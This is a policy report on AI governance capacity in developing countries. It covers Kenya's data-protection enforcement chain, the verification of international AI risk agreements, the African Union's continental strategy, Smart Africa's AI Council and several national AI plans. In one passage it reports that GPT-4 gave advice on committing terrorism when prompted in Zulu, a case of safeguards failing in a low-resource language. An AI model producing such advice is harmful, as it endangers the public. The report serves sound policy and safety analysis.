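# Building AI governance and regulatory capacity in developing-country governments

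## What regulatory capacity is and why a risk agreement would need it

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to make rules that people and firms follow. This takes well-written rules and someone with the power to apply them, find out when a firm breaks them, and make the firm stop. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are trying to build this ability for artificial intelligence, often with money, training or model texts from abroad. This help is called capacity building, and a developing country whose government receives it is called a recipient state.

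Most of this work concerns domestic harms, such as unfair credit decisions or misuse of personal data. It may also matter for a risk agreement, meaning an international agreement to limit or monitor dangerous AI development. No such agreement exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that extreme shared risks could push even rival powers to cooperate, as in arms control, but that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. An agreement that capped the computing power used in a training run, for example, would therefore matter wherever large numbers of AI chips could be located, including in countries that build no advanced AI.

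### Strategies, laws and regulators

A national AI strategy is a published government plan that sets aims, picks priority sectors and assigns tasks. It usually isn't legally binding, so a government can let it lapse without breaking any rule. Kenya's 2025 strategy was estimated to cost 152 billion shillings over five years, but Paul Kimumwe, writing for the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA, found no dedicated line for it in the 2026/27 national budget.

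A law creates duties that a court can enforce. Guidelines and ethics codes ("soft law") sit between strategies and laws. They set out what firms should do, but firms face no legal consequence for ignoring them. A regulator is a public body with the legal power to apply a law to particular people and firms, as a central bank does with lenders. A data protection authority is the regulator for personal data. It is often the first regulator to deal with AI, because software that scores, ranks or recognises people uses their personal data. A country can therefore have a regulator with some power over AI but no AI law. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study of a 2026 workshop in Nairobi, reports that most African countries already have public bodies with relevant powers, but that those bodies have limited technical ability to assess risks specific to AI.

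### From a written rule to an enforced one

Kenya is a good model because its *Data Protection Act* (2019) has a separate provision for nearly every step between the rule and its enforcement. In a hypothetical case, Achieng, a market trader in Kisumu, applies for a loan through a phone app. Software copies her contacts, scores her and refuses her within seconds. No person looks at the application, and nobody tells her that the decision was automated.

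She first needs a legal power that covers what happened. Section 35 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects her and was made by software alone. The lender will answer that she ticked a consent box, and consent is one of the exceptions. But the lender has to prove that she consented, and its duty to notify her in writing that software alone made the decision is in a separate subsection without those exceptions. She can then ask for a new decision with a person involved. In a country with only an AI strategy, she would have no legal basis for a complaint.

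Next, the Act creates a named body, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). The Public Service Commission sends three names to the president, who appoints one as commissioner with the National Assembly's approval for a single six-year term. The commissioner must act independently. Many AI plans do not get past this step. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), by two former Bangladeshi civil servants, reports that the Responsible AI Office in Ghana's strategy still did not exist.

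The office then needs staff and a budget. The commissioner may appoint as many people as the work requires, but in practice the budget limits the number. The money comes from the National Assembly and from grants and gifts, so a foreign donor can fund the office directly. The staff must investigate and conclude each complaint within ninety days. In *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), a High Court case about a lender, the regulator told the court that it had not handled an earlier batch of complaints about digital lenders because they fell outside that period.

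If an officer does open Achieng's file, she needs information that only the lender holds. The commissioner can order the lender to hand over records in a legible form or to answer under oath, and can search its premises with a court warrant. Obstruction carries a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. AI complicates this step more than the others. An officer who has the lender's entire scoring model may still not learn why the lender refused Achieng, unless she has the skill to test the model or the budget to hire someone who does. If the lender rents the model from a company abroad, the Act may still cover that company, since it extends to foreign firms that process the data of people in Kenya, but a Kenyan warrant does not authorize a search of offices in another country.

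The regulator then issues its decision, called a determination. A typical one is short. The ODPC's *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* (2026), about a man whom a lender contacted over a loan he knew nothing about, is five pages long. The commissioner can also serve an enforcement notice, which must name the broken provision, list the remedies, and allow at least 21 days to carry them out. A notice to Achieng's lender might require it to inform refused applicants in writing and offer human review on request.

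If the lender ignores the notice, the commissioner can fine it up to five million shillings or one per cent of its previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of 100 million shillings therefore risks at most one million, while one with a turnover of ten billion risks at most five million, or 0.05 per cent of its turnover. That is a weak deterrent for a large firm, though customers can also claim compensation.

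A fine also has to survive in court. Mulla Pride, which ran the loan products KeCredit and FairKash, received notice of complaints in June 2023, an enforcement notice in August and a penalty of 2,975,000 shillings in September. In October it went to the High Court, arguing that the regulator had never checked its answers and had published no standard for the evidence it wanted. The judge dismissed the case 21 months later because the company should have used the ordinary appeal in section 64 of the Act. The penalty stood, but the court never ruled on whether the regulator had acted fairly or on the parties' dispute over how the ceiling on fines applies. Business Daily's *Court upholds Sh900,000 fine on digital lender for privacy breach* describes another case, in which a judge upheld compensation for three people whom a defaulter had listed as guarantors or emergency contacts. The regulator's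 decisions can therefore hold up, though two rulings are too few to show how often they do.

Last, the regulator reports to others. Within three months of the end of each financial year, the commissioner must send the minister a report on the office's work, including any obstacles it faced. Achieng's complaint appears in it as part of a total. The minister then has three more months to put the report before the National Assembly.

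The Act exempts the processing of personal data from most of its rules when the processing is necessary for national security or the public interest, so the regulator is much weaker when the state itself runs the software. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that AI governance needs governments that obey their own rules, and they accuse Kenya's government of using AI to promote its side during the 2024 tax protests. A risk agreement would face the same difficulty wherever the government itself has the chips.

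### Implementing, monitoring and verifying

To carry out an agreement with other states, a government needs more than a regulator that answers complaints. It has to implement the agreement, which means making and enforcing the domestic rules that the agreement requires. The UN Environment Programme's *Guidelines on Compliance with and Enforcement of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* use "implementation" a little more broadly, for all the laws, policies and other measures by which a state meets its obligations. The government also has to monitor, which means finding out what happens on its territory and reporting it, and to verify, which means producing evidence of compliance that other states can trust.

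*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification in arms control as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply. Monitoring is how that information is collected. The government under scrutiny does not make the judgement. An expert panel that reported to the United Nations (2007) left the final decision on compliance to the states that are party to a treaty, even where an international body does the checking. A recipient state's role in verification is to supply good evidence and let others test it.

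The three tasks draw on the enforcement steps differently:

| Step | Implementing | Monitoring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | To forbid, limit or license an activity | To make firms register and declare what they do | To admit foreign inspectors and share firms' records |
| Named body | Applies the rule | Collects declarations and looks for gaps | Deals with other states as the "national authority", the office a treaty requires each state to name |
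| Staff and budget | Investigators and lawyers | People who can find activity that nobody declared | People who can produce technical records for outside experts |
| Access to information | On the firm in question | Across the whole territory | Also on the government's own sites |
| Decision | Essential | Not essential | Other states make it |
| Penalty that survives in court | Essential | Needed against firms that hide or lie | Helps to show that the rules are real |
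| Report to others | Useful | Essential | Essential, in a form that others can check |

A complaints office would first fall short on monitoring. Achieng knew that the app had refused her, but no one is notified when a data centre starts a large training run, so the regulator has to look for it. Kenya's commissioner can do this for personal data through registration, inspections and investigations she starts herself. A regulator with the same powers over computing would still need people who know what to look for.

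Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to have laws and border controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the 2007 panel found that some states that wanted to comply lacked the capacity to do so. The panel also distinguished accidental breaches, which advice and capacity building can correct, from deliberate ones, which training won't fix and which probably call for stronger measures.

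Verifying compliance is harder still, because other states may distrust the government that supplies the evidence. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A competent regulator can help a good deal with the first task by keeping accurate records. For the second, Baker and colleagues propose security features in chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Much of the hardware is unbuilt or untested, and a recipient state could not supply it by training more officials.

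National reports would still matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs self-reporting with verification, and the environmental guidelines suggest that national reports might be the main source of information for verification. The guidelines also advise a state to assess whether it can comply, and to fix any gaps, before it ratifies.

### Who supplies support, and what the evidence can show

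*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper mainly on cybersecurity, distinguishes capacity gaps in infrastructure, technical talent and having a voice in international forums from the inability to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. Only the last is a lack of regulatory capacity in the strict sense, though a shortage of talent contributes to it. A country can have a data centre and a thousand trained programmers and still have nobody to take Achieng's complaint.

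The main suppliers of support work on all of these gaps:

- The African Union sets common aims through its Continental AI Strategy of 2024, which the OECD summarises as fifteen action areas over 2025 to 2030.
- Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025), brings governments, companies and researchers together in that council.
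- UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, offers governments a readiness assessment, a structured review of a country's laws, policies and institutions.
- The OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, is preparing a toolkit of policy guidance and drew on officials from 12 African countries for it in Nairobi in March 2026.
- The UN Development Programme assesses countries' AI landscapes on request, and UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 such assessments since 2024, with ten more under way.
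- The World Bank lends to governments and publishes research for them, including the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which treats governments as enablers, users and regulators of AI.
- Bilateral donors are single governments that give aid directly, such as Germany, whose agency GIZ worked with Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh according to Chowdhury and Das.

Has this support produced regulators that can take a complaint like Achieng's through every step? Would such regulators be enough for a state to implement, monitor and verify a risk agreement? The answers could easily differ. A state might run an excellent data protection authority and still be unable to detect a hidden cluster of chips. A state with hardly any chips might meet its obligations with a small office and an honest annual report.

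Official texts and indices help answer the first question, but only its early steps. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) records 76 gains in enforceability since its 2024 edition, 67 in countries of the Global North and nine in those of the Global South. These figures help show where governments have moved from soft law to binding rules, but they don't measure whether regulators have the staff to enforce those rules.

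Regulators' case records can show that an office is enforcing the law. In January 2026, Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, gave her office's totals as 357 determinations, 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants*. Such figures omit breaches that nobody complained about, and they cannot be used to separate the effect of foreign support from what the government would have done anyway. That requires evaluations, ideally trials that compare offices or officials who received help with similar ones who did not.

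All the evidence on why a risk agreement would need regulatory capacity is indirect. Proposed agreements set out what their drafters would require of a state, which may be far from what governments would sign. Earlier treaties on weapons, pollutants and money laundering have a long record that includes small and poor states, but their lessons apply only as far as AI chips resemble uranium or refrigerant gases. Existing controls on AI chips are closest in subject, but their record is short, and the most important of them are export rules imposed by a supplier country. They are therefore better evidence of how host countries respond to pressure than of how they would carry out obligations they had negotiated themselves.

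## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy and Smart Africa

African governments get regional guidance on AI mainly from two organisations. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Smart Africa is a smaller alliance of governments, companies and development partners. Its Africa AI Council, set up in 2025, works on many of the same issues. Neither the strategy nor the Council's advice is binding. Their effect depends on how governments use them and on whether the shared bodies the AU has promised start work.

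### What the AU asks of governments

The strategy took five years to produce. In 2019 a committee of African communications ministers called for a working group on a common African position on AI. The committee approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023, and the AU Commission, the union's executive arm, held online consultations in April 2024. The Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the final text at its 18–19 July 2024 session in Accra.

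The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has fifteen action areas. The first is governance, the eleventh is safety standards and the fourteenth is African participation in global AI governance. Most of the others cover wider use of AI in public services, farming, health, schools and businesses, and the data, computing power, skills and investment needed for it. Regulation is a small part of this development plan, and a government that follows the whole text has to both promote and regulate AI.

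On governance, the AU gives member states five kinds of work:

1. Apply the laws they already have. The AU lists laws on personal data, consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity, intellectual property and several other subjects. It wants states to pass these and carry them out in full, and then to review whether they need amending for AI.
2. Find the gaps. The AU's examples are protection for gig workers, standards for the AI systems that governments buy, and approval of AI as a medical device.
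3. Write a national AI strategy, after open public consultation, that fits the country's development priorities.
4. Introduce assessment tools and independent review. One such tool is UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, with which a project team examines the harm that its system might do.
5. Support continuing African-led research on new risks and on which governance tools work, including trials of new rules in a controlled setting.

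Starting with existing laws suits a government with few officials. Kenya fined Mulla Pride under an ordinary data protection law two years before the country had an AI strategy. The OECD similarly concluded from its Nairobi workshop that, where capacity is limited, better enforcement of existing rules may achieve more than new institutions.

Among its supporting actions, the AU wants to help member states set up independent institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people "access to redress and remedy". Of the actions listed, this would matter most to Achieng, the refused borrower. The AU also proposes model laws that states can adapt and public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, with details of past incidents and how to complain. But it specifies no minimum powers, staff or budget for an oversight institution. It also calls for councils to lay the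 foundations of national strategies, so a government could set up a council with no power over firms and still report progress.

### Safety, security and the proposed ethics board

The strategy's section on safety and security is mostly about misuse. The AU defines a safe and secure system as one that malicious people cannot get into, that does not leak data, and whose operators find and contain any breach quickly. It lists threats from generative AI: cyber-attacks, scams and illegal surveillance, fake media that erode trust in government, and physical danger once AI runs critical infrastructure or military systems. It also warns that a military system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to keep raising its guard in response to the other.

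The strategy's remedies are an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety, an annual conference and better national cybersecurity. These would build knowledge or protect systems already in use, but none would require developers to test models before release or governments to limit what developers may train. The most extreme risks appear only in a later section, where the AU assigns its Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "existential risks of AI".

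The regional AI Ethics Board is the proposal closest to the needs of a risk agreement, because it would review powerful systems before anyone built them. The AU describes it in one sentence, as an independent body that would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies. The AU does not define "large-scale", for example by computing power. It also doesn't require anyone to apply or say what happens if the board objects.

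Ethics committees in medical research can enforce their decisions because hospitals and funders turn away studies without approval. An AI board would need similar backing, such as data centres that refuse to sell computing time for unapproved training runs. That would take national laws or contracts, which the AU leaves to others.

The board might also have little to review. The AU lists a lack of computers powerful enough to train large models among Africa's main barriers. Foreign laboratories affect African societies through products trained elsewhere, and would have no reason to seek the board's approval unless African states made it a condition of doing business. The board would matter most if a foreign company rented an African data centre for a large training run.

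### The timetable and what exists so far

Phase one covers 2025 and 2026, when the AU planned to start all its activities, above all governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and staff training. It also planned to create an AI advisory board and designate centres of excellence. Phase two, which covers the core projects, begins in 2028 after a review in 2027, according to the strategy's text, though press summaries such as PovoNews's often date it from 2027. The strategy runs only to 2030, which leaves at most three years for the core projects.

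With phase one almost over, the AU's main promises stand as follows. "Unconfirmed" leaves open that the AU has set something up.

| What the AU promised | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | In use by April 2025, according to the AU |
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | An advisory group with a similar task exists |
| Advisory board on AI | Unconfirmed |
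| Regional AI Ethics Board | Unconfirmed |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Unconfirmed |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Unconfirmed |
| Readiness index and public dashboard | Unconfirmed |
| Regional fund for responsible AI | Unconfirmed |
| Mid-term review | Due in 2027 |

The evidence for the implementation plan is an AU statement, carried by Future Media News (2025), that the AU is already using the plan to support member states. The advisory group is better documented. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*, the AU's Peace and Security Council set it up to work from 2024 to 2028, with one member from each of the AU's five regions. The group advises on AI in peace and security and does not regulate commercial AI.

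The AU has also held meetings on subjects close to that of the promised conference. *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), an African Union press release, describes a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from more than 40 African countries, but the dialogue was about AI development and regulation in general.

The readiness index would track each state's progress in the priority areas of its own national strategy. A state with an easy plan could therefore score well, while states without a strategy, still the majority in April 2026, would have nothing to score. States would evaluate themselves and supply information on budgets, funding and targets. Published budgets would be useful because they would expose unfunded strategies like Kenya's. But the index would track policies rather than computing, so it would give no warning of a large training run.

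The AU wants AI development to rely mainly on African governments and companies. It names no sum for carrying out the strategy, but it plans two financing forums by 2030 and a regional fund that would draw on development, private and philanthropic money. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the former African Development Bank president Akinwumi Adesina proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund. This is his own proposal, separate from the AU's fund, and judging by its name, it seems meant to finance technology more than regulators.

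### Smart Africa and its Africa AI Council

Smart Africa began at a 2013 summit in Kigali, where seven countries (Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso) adopted a joint manifesto on digital development. Its board has since grown to 42 African heads of state, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release from the alliance. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board. It also has seats for the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, the head of the UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU) and representatives of companies and development partners.

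Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed the Africa AI Council in Kigali in April 2025. The alliance was expected to present the fifteen members at a summit there that month, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*, but the board named them only in November, after a call for nominations drew more than 400 applications. The Council first met in person at the mobile industry's trade fair in Barcelona, as Wolfenden (2026) reported in early March 2026 in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*.

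Seven of the Council's fifteen members are the ministers responsible for digital affairs in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Four of the eight independent members are executives of Google, Microsoft, Orange and the AI company InstaDeep. The other four are the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, two specialists in African-language technology and data science, and the head of a Tunisian technology news outlet. The companies know the market, but some of them would have to follow any rules the Council recommended. None of the fifteen members runs a regulator or has the job of enforcing such rules.

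The Council's formal task is to make recommendations. Reports of its first meeting mention progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decisions. Qhala, a Kenyan company that assesses social impact, raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation for the Council's strategic plan. ITWeb Africa reports that Qhala is also working on an AI governance toolkit, an index of AI talent and a framework for a pan-African research centre.

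The newest addition is the AI Leaders Collective, which Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL) announced on 1 December 2026. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes short projects that would each have officials, researchers and companies work on one question from the Council's six working groups (infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance). The announcement did not give dates for the first projects or explain how the organisers would choose participants.

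The Africa AI Council's remit overlaps with the AU's. In its strategy, the AU gives its Commission the "oversight and coordinating role" in a continental AI mechanism that would bring together member states and regional blocs, and promises an advisory board for policy-makers. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reports that the Council will lead continental coordination on computing, data, skills, markets and governance policies. A ministry that wants advice on a draft AI law could reasonably go to either the AU or the Council.

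The two organisations have existing ties. By 2018, the AU's infrastructure commissioner was co-chairing Smart Africa's steering committee (African Union, *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee*, 2018). A Smart Africa official contributed to the AU strategy, and the AU Commission helped select the Council's members. These ties make open rivalry less likely, but they don't settle which body a government should follow when their advice differs. At least a dozen AU members do not belong to Smart Africa, so the Council cannot simply take over the AU's role.

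### Should African states pool their AI expertise?

Few African regulators could afford their own team to test AI models. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue that regulators should share one. The three researchers expect advanced AI to do disproportionate harm in Africa, partly because foreign developers' safeguards work less well there. Language models make more false claims in African languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Newer models may do better, but a developer that tests mainly in English could still miss such failures.

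The other main argument for a shared team is that AI is improving too fast to rely on national plans alone. Published plans for building national AI governance run for twelve months to two years or more, and a shared team could start work while those plans catch up.

Under one proposal, the Council would begin with a temporary working group of existing African experts, who would agree on a common position on AI risks and present it in international forums. A permanent regional task force would follow. It would check that AI models used in Africa meet safety standards and study how the risks appear locally, which governments now know little about. As countries built their own safety units, they would use the task force to exchange methods. None of the Council's six working groups is devoted to safety, so the subject presumably falls to the one on governance.

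Pooling expertise across countries would help with the technical work of enforcement much more than with making companies comply. A regional team could test a lender's scoring model for Kenya's data commissioner and train officials from countries that have no specialists. But it could not make the lender hand over the model or pay a fine, because those powers come from national law. In a country without a working regulator, nobody could act on the team's report.

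In line with this division, the OECD recommends regional coordination on shared computing, common standards and cross-border data, and asks each government to name a contact point for the work.

A regional team might be more useful under a risk agreement, because other states might trust its evidence more than a single government's. A team run by several governments would be a little harder for any one of them to control. Its inspectors would still need a legal right to enter a data centre, which only the host state or a treaty could give them.

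**Non-binding mandates.** Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, analysed 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Apart from the continental strategy and a handful of directives, he found mostly broader digital policies and communiqués, which he reads as a sign of non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. In his account, the AU publishes plans before it has the means to carry them out because the plans help it attract money and political support, so he doesn't regard this as simple failure. His test is whether the AU meets the strategy's early targets. The unconfirmed entries in the table suggest that it is behind, but they don't prove it. His analysis also covers only what the AU publishes, not how ministries respond.

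The AU has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Turobov, and Tombe and Kilungu want it to take part in UN discussions of these weapons. A common AU position could also help small states in negotiating an agreement on AI risks. The AU says that travel costs and a lack of technical knowledge keep African officials out of many meetings on AI.

The continental effort relies partly on donors. UNESCO gave technical support for the AU strategy, and Gates Foundation money helped start the Council's planning. The OECD lists falling aid among the obstacles to carrying out AI strategies. When a donor stops paying for a national office, only one country loses it, but closing a shared task force would immediately leave every country that had relied on it instead of hiring its own staff without help. Regular contributions from member states would reduce this risk,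 but they would have to come out of budgets that often don't cover national plans.

The regional route has been slow. The Council first met in person eleven months after the endorsement, and twenty months after the endorsement Smart Africa was still announcing new arrangements to support its working groups. That is already as long as many of the national timetables that Wiaterek and her co-authors thought too slow. Their argument for sharing scarce experts still holds, but their argument that the regional route is faster looks weak.

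The Institute for Security Studies reports the view that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa does not own, since the continent depends on American, Chinese and European firms and on data centres in the Middle East. Africa also generates only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, which limits what it can build. These constraints are a better argument against hopes of self-sufficiency than against regulation. Kenya can punish a lender for how it treats borrowers in Kenya, whoever built the lender's software. The objection is stronger for the training of advanced models, because a state with no large data centres has no such training to regulate.

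Some governments are working in smaller groups. Six Francophone West African countries adopted a shared AI governance framework in July 2026, in an initiative led by the advocacy organisation Niyel (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). In November, a draft AI strategy for the East African Community, a regional bloc that includes Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, was before its ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). A small bloc needs agreement from fewer governments, and its members are more likely to face the same companies.

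Each new text also takes up officials' time. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, has its own plan, the *AI Roadmap for Africa*, which covers the same years as the continental strategy. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* describes an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence from the 2025 Kigali summit. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports on a new Africa Public Interest AI Council, which also plans to advise governments but is separate from Smart Africa's similarly named council. Kenya's digital ministry has to deal with the AU strategy, a seat on Smart Africa's council, the East African draft and its own national plan. While officials attend the related meetings, they are unavailable to regulators at home, who need people able to examine a lender's software.

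## National AI strategies, draft laws and the indices that score them

When the AU adopted its continental strategy and asked member states to write national ones, few had already done so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* names six that had: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Nigeria and Senegal. By spring 2025 a tracker run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, listed fifteen national documents, according to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape!* (2026). Twelve were strategies and three were policies, though Carnegie's researchers found little difference between the two in practice.

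The best-documented count of African Union members with a national AI strategy is 15, which is a minimum for late 2026. Most members had no strategy in April 2026, so the total then was at most 27 of 55. More strategies are coming, including one from Gabon, whose government and development partners were reviewing a draft at the end of November, as Whitehead reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*.

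Counts differ because researchers disagree about what to count. In the same spring that Carnegie listed fifteen documents, the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* counted at least eight adopted strategies and five more in preparation. Nigeria appears on lists for 2024, but the OECD dates its strategy to September 2025. Carnegie also lists Libya for 2024, and Whitehead's *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) reports that the prime minister launched the strategy in June 2026. These totals don't measure how many governments are carrying out their plans.

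Binding AI laws are much rarer than national strategies. In early 2024, Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* found no African country with formal AI regulation. By June 2026, Kenya and Ethiopia had draft laws before their parliaments, while Egypt, Morocco and Nigeria were considering legislation. Nigerian lawmakers had introduced several bills since 2021 and merged them in December 2024, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. Nigeria still had no stand-alone AI law in August 2026, according to a study by Buza and Taha (2026) for the research group Digital Policy Alert.

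Some governments outside Africa have moved faster. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one the next month. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it a year later. All three texts sort AI systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does.

### Four plans compared

A national AI plan is more likely to work if it names a body to carry it out, funds that body, sets dates and has some legal force. The plans of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa have different weaknesses on these points.

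| Country | Body | Period | Legal form | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Proposed AI task force; planned AI risk and safety institute | 2025–2030 | Strategy, not binding | Senate committee advises against the AI Bill, December 2026 |
| Nigeria | Communications ministry and its technology agency, NITDA | 2025–2029 | Strategy; no AI law as of August 2026 | Government publishes a two-year list of results, April 2026 |
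| Rwanda | Proposed Responsible AI Office | July 2023 to June 2028 | Policy | Government approves a National AI Agency, June 2026 |
| South Africa | Depends on the next plan | Next plan due by late February 2027 | 2024 framework; draft policy withdrawn | President promises an action plan, November 2026 |

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) sets its most precise targets for hardware. The government wants three data centres able to run AI and a national AI chip factory within five years. The strategy gives no dates for its governance projects, which include a national AI policy, local safety standards with audits to enforce them, a national AI risk and safety institute, and an AI act to follow "as AI matures in Kenya".

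The government's plan for measuring progress on governance is also weak. Its indicators include the numbers of policies implemented, safety standards and regulations adopted, and laws reviewed and enacted. A ministry could do well on all of these without anyone inspecting a firm. Another indicator, a fall in reported incidents, could even discourage enforcement. The government will use it to judge the same objective that includes a planned complaints system for harm from AI, perhaps run through the ombudsman. A complaints office that people trusted would receive more reports, at least at first, and so would appear to be failing.

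Kenya's national AI strategy has an estimated cost of 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion), half of it for digital infrastructure (Kimani, 2025, *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*). The ministry thanks Germany, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) for helping to produce the text. The Treasury has been less willing to give the strategy a budget line than donors were to help write it.

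The Government of Kenya's *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that several regulators work separately, without a common approach to AI. But it repeats the strategy's governance projects almost unchanged and still gives them no individual dates. Its annexes sort recommended measures into two periods, 2026–2027 and 2028–2030, and many of the cells contain only a row of dots. Hardware again gets more detail, with a first AI data centre in Baringo, a second in Nairobi, and large language models trained in Kenya by 2030.

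A risk agreement might require the government to report what customers train in these data centres. The planned safety institute could do this reporting if the government gave it the legal power, but unlike the data centres, it has no timetable.

Kenya's attempt to pass an AI law has gone badly. At the launch of the national AI strategy in March 2025, the minister, William Kabogo, promised Parliament an AI bill within four months, even though the strategy put legislation last. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. In October 2026 a Senate committee rejected it because its harsh penalties and compliance rules could hold back local firms, according to Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026). In December the committee formally advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait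 for a national policy before passing a law, as Whitehead reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026).

The committee has in effect returned to the strategy's own order of work, so this isn't necessarily a failure. It also leaves the data protection commissioner as the main official Achieng can complain to. But the national policy was still a draft in August, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026).

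Nigeria's strategy has a clearer chain of command, with a ministry in the lead and an existing agency, NITDA, to carry out much of the work. It proposes an AI regulator, but creating one would require a law. According to Balogun, a journalist at BusinessDay, a 2025 review of African AI policies found that Nigeria was strong on implementation but short of committed financing.

In its account of implementation, NCAIR (2026), Nigeria's national AI research centre, lists more than 120 active start-ups, a coding festival with over 5,000 participants, more than ten national conferences and a 100 million naira fund for start-ups in partnership with Google. The fund is worth well under $100,000 at recent exchange rates. The list may be good evidence of a growing industry, but it has little bearing on whether an official could make a firm correct a harmful system.

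Rwanda's policy came earlier than the other three and has the clearest timetable, running by financial year from 2023/24 to 2027/28. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, reports that a utilities regulator helped the ministry write the policy, and that it proposes a Responsible AI Office, a task force on data sharing and a feasibility study for a very large data centre to serve the continent. The office would coordinate public-sector pilots, so it would not police companies.

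In June 2026, three years into its five-year AI policy, Rwanda's government approved a National AI Agency (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). Hiring staff and giving them powers comes after approval and takes longer. Even so, Rwanda is closer to having a dedicated institution than Kenya, whose strategy is far longer.

South Africa published a policy framework in 2024 and a full draft policy by April 2026. Whitehead's *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (2026), which iAfrica carried on 21 April, called the publication a turning point for organisations that use AI. The government withdrew the draft before the end of April. In November President Cyril Ramaphosa promised a national action plan within 90 days, according to Whitehead's *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (2026). That is a short time to write a plan, especially if the government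 means to consult the public. It may be enough to list tasks and the departments responsible for them, which would arguably be more useful than another statement of principles.

African AI plans generally give much more weight to opportunities than to risks, as Yilma and Wodajo (2026) observe in *Strategy as governance*. This emphasis makes sense for governments that want investment and better public services.

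### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock offer a theory of why governments so often produce the outward form of an institution without its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry. "Isomorphic" means having the same shape, and the comparison comes from biology, where predators leave some harmless snakes alone because they have the colours of venomous ones.

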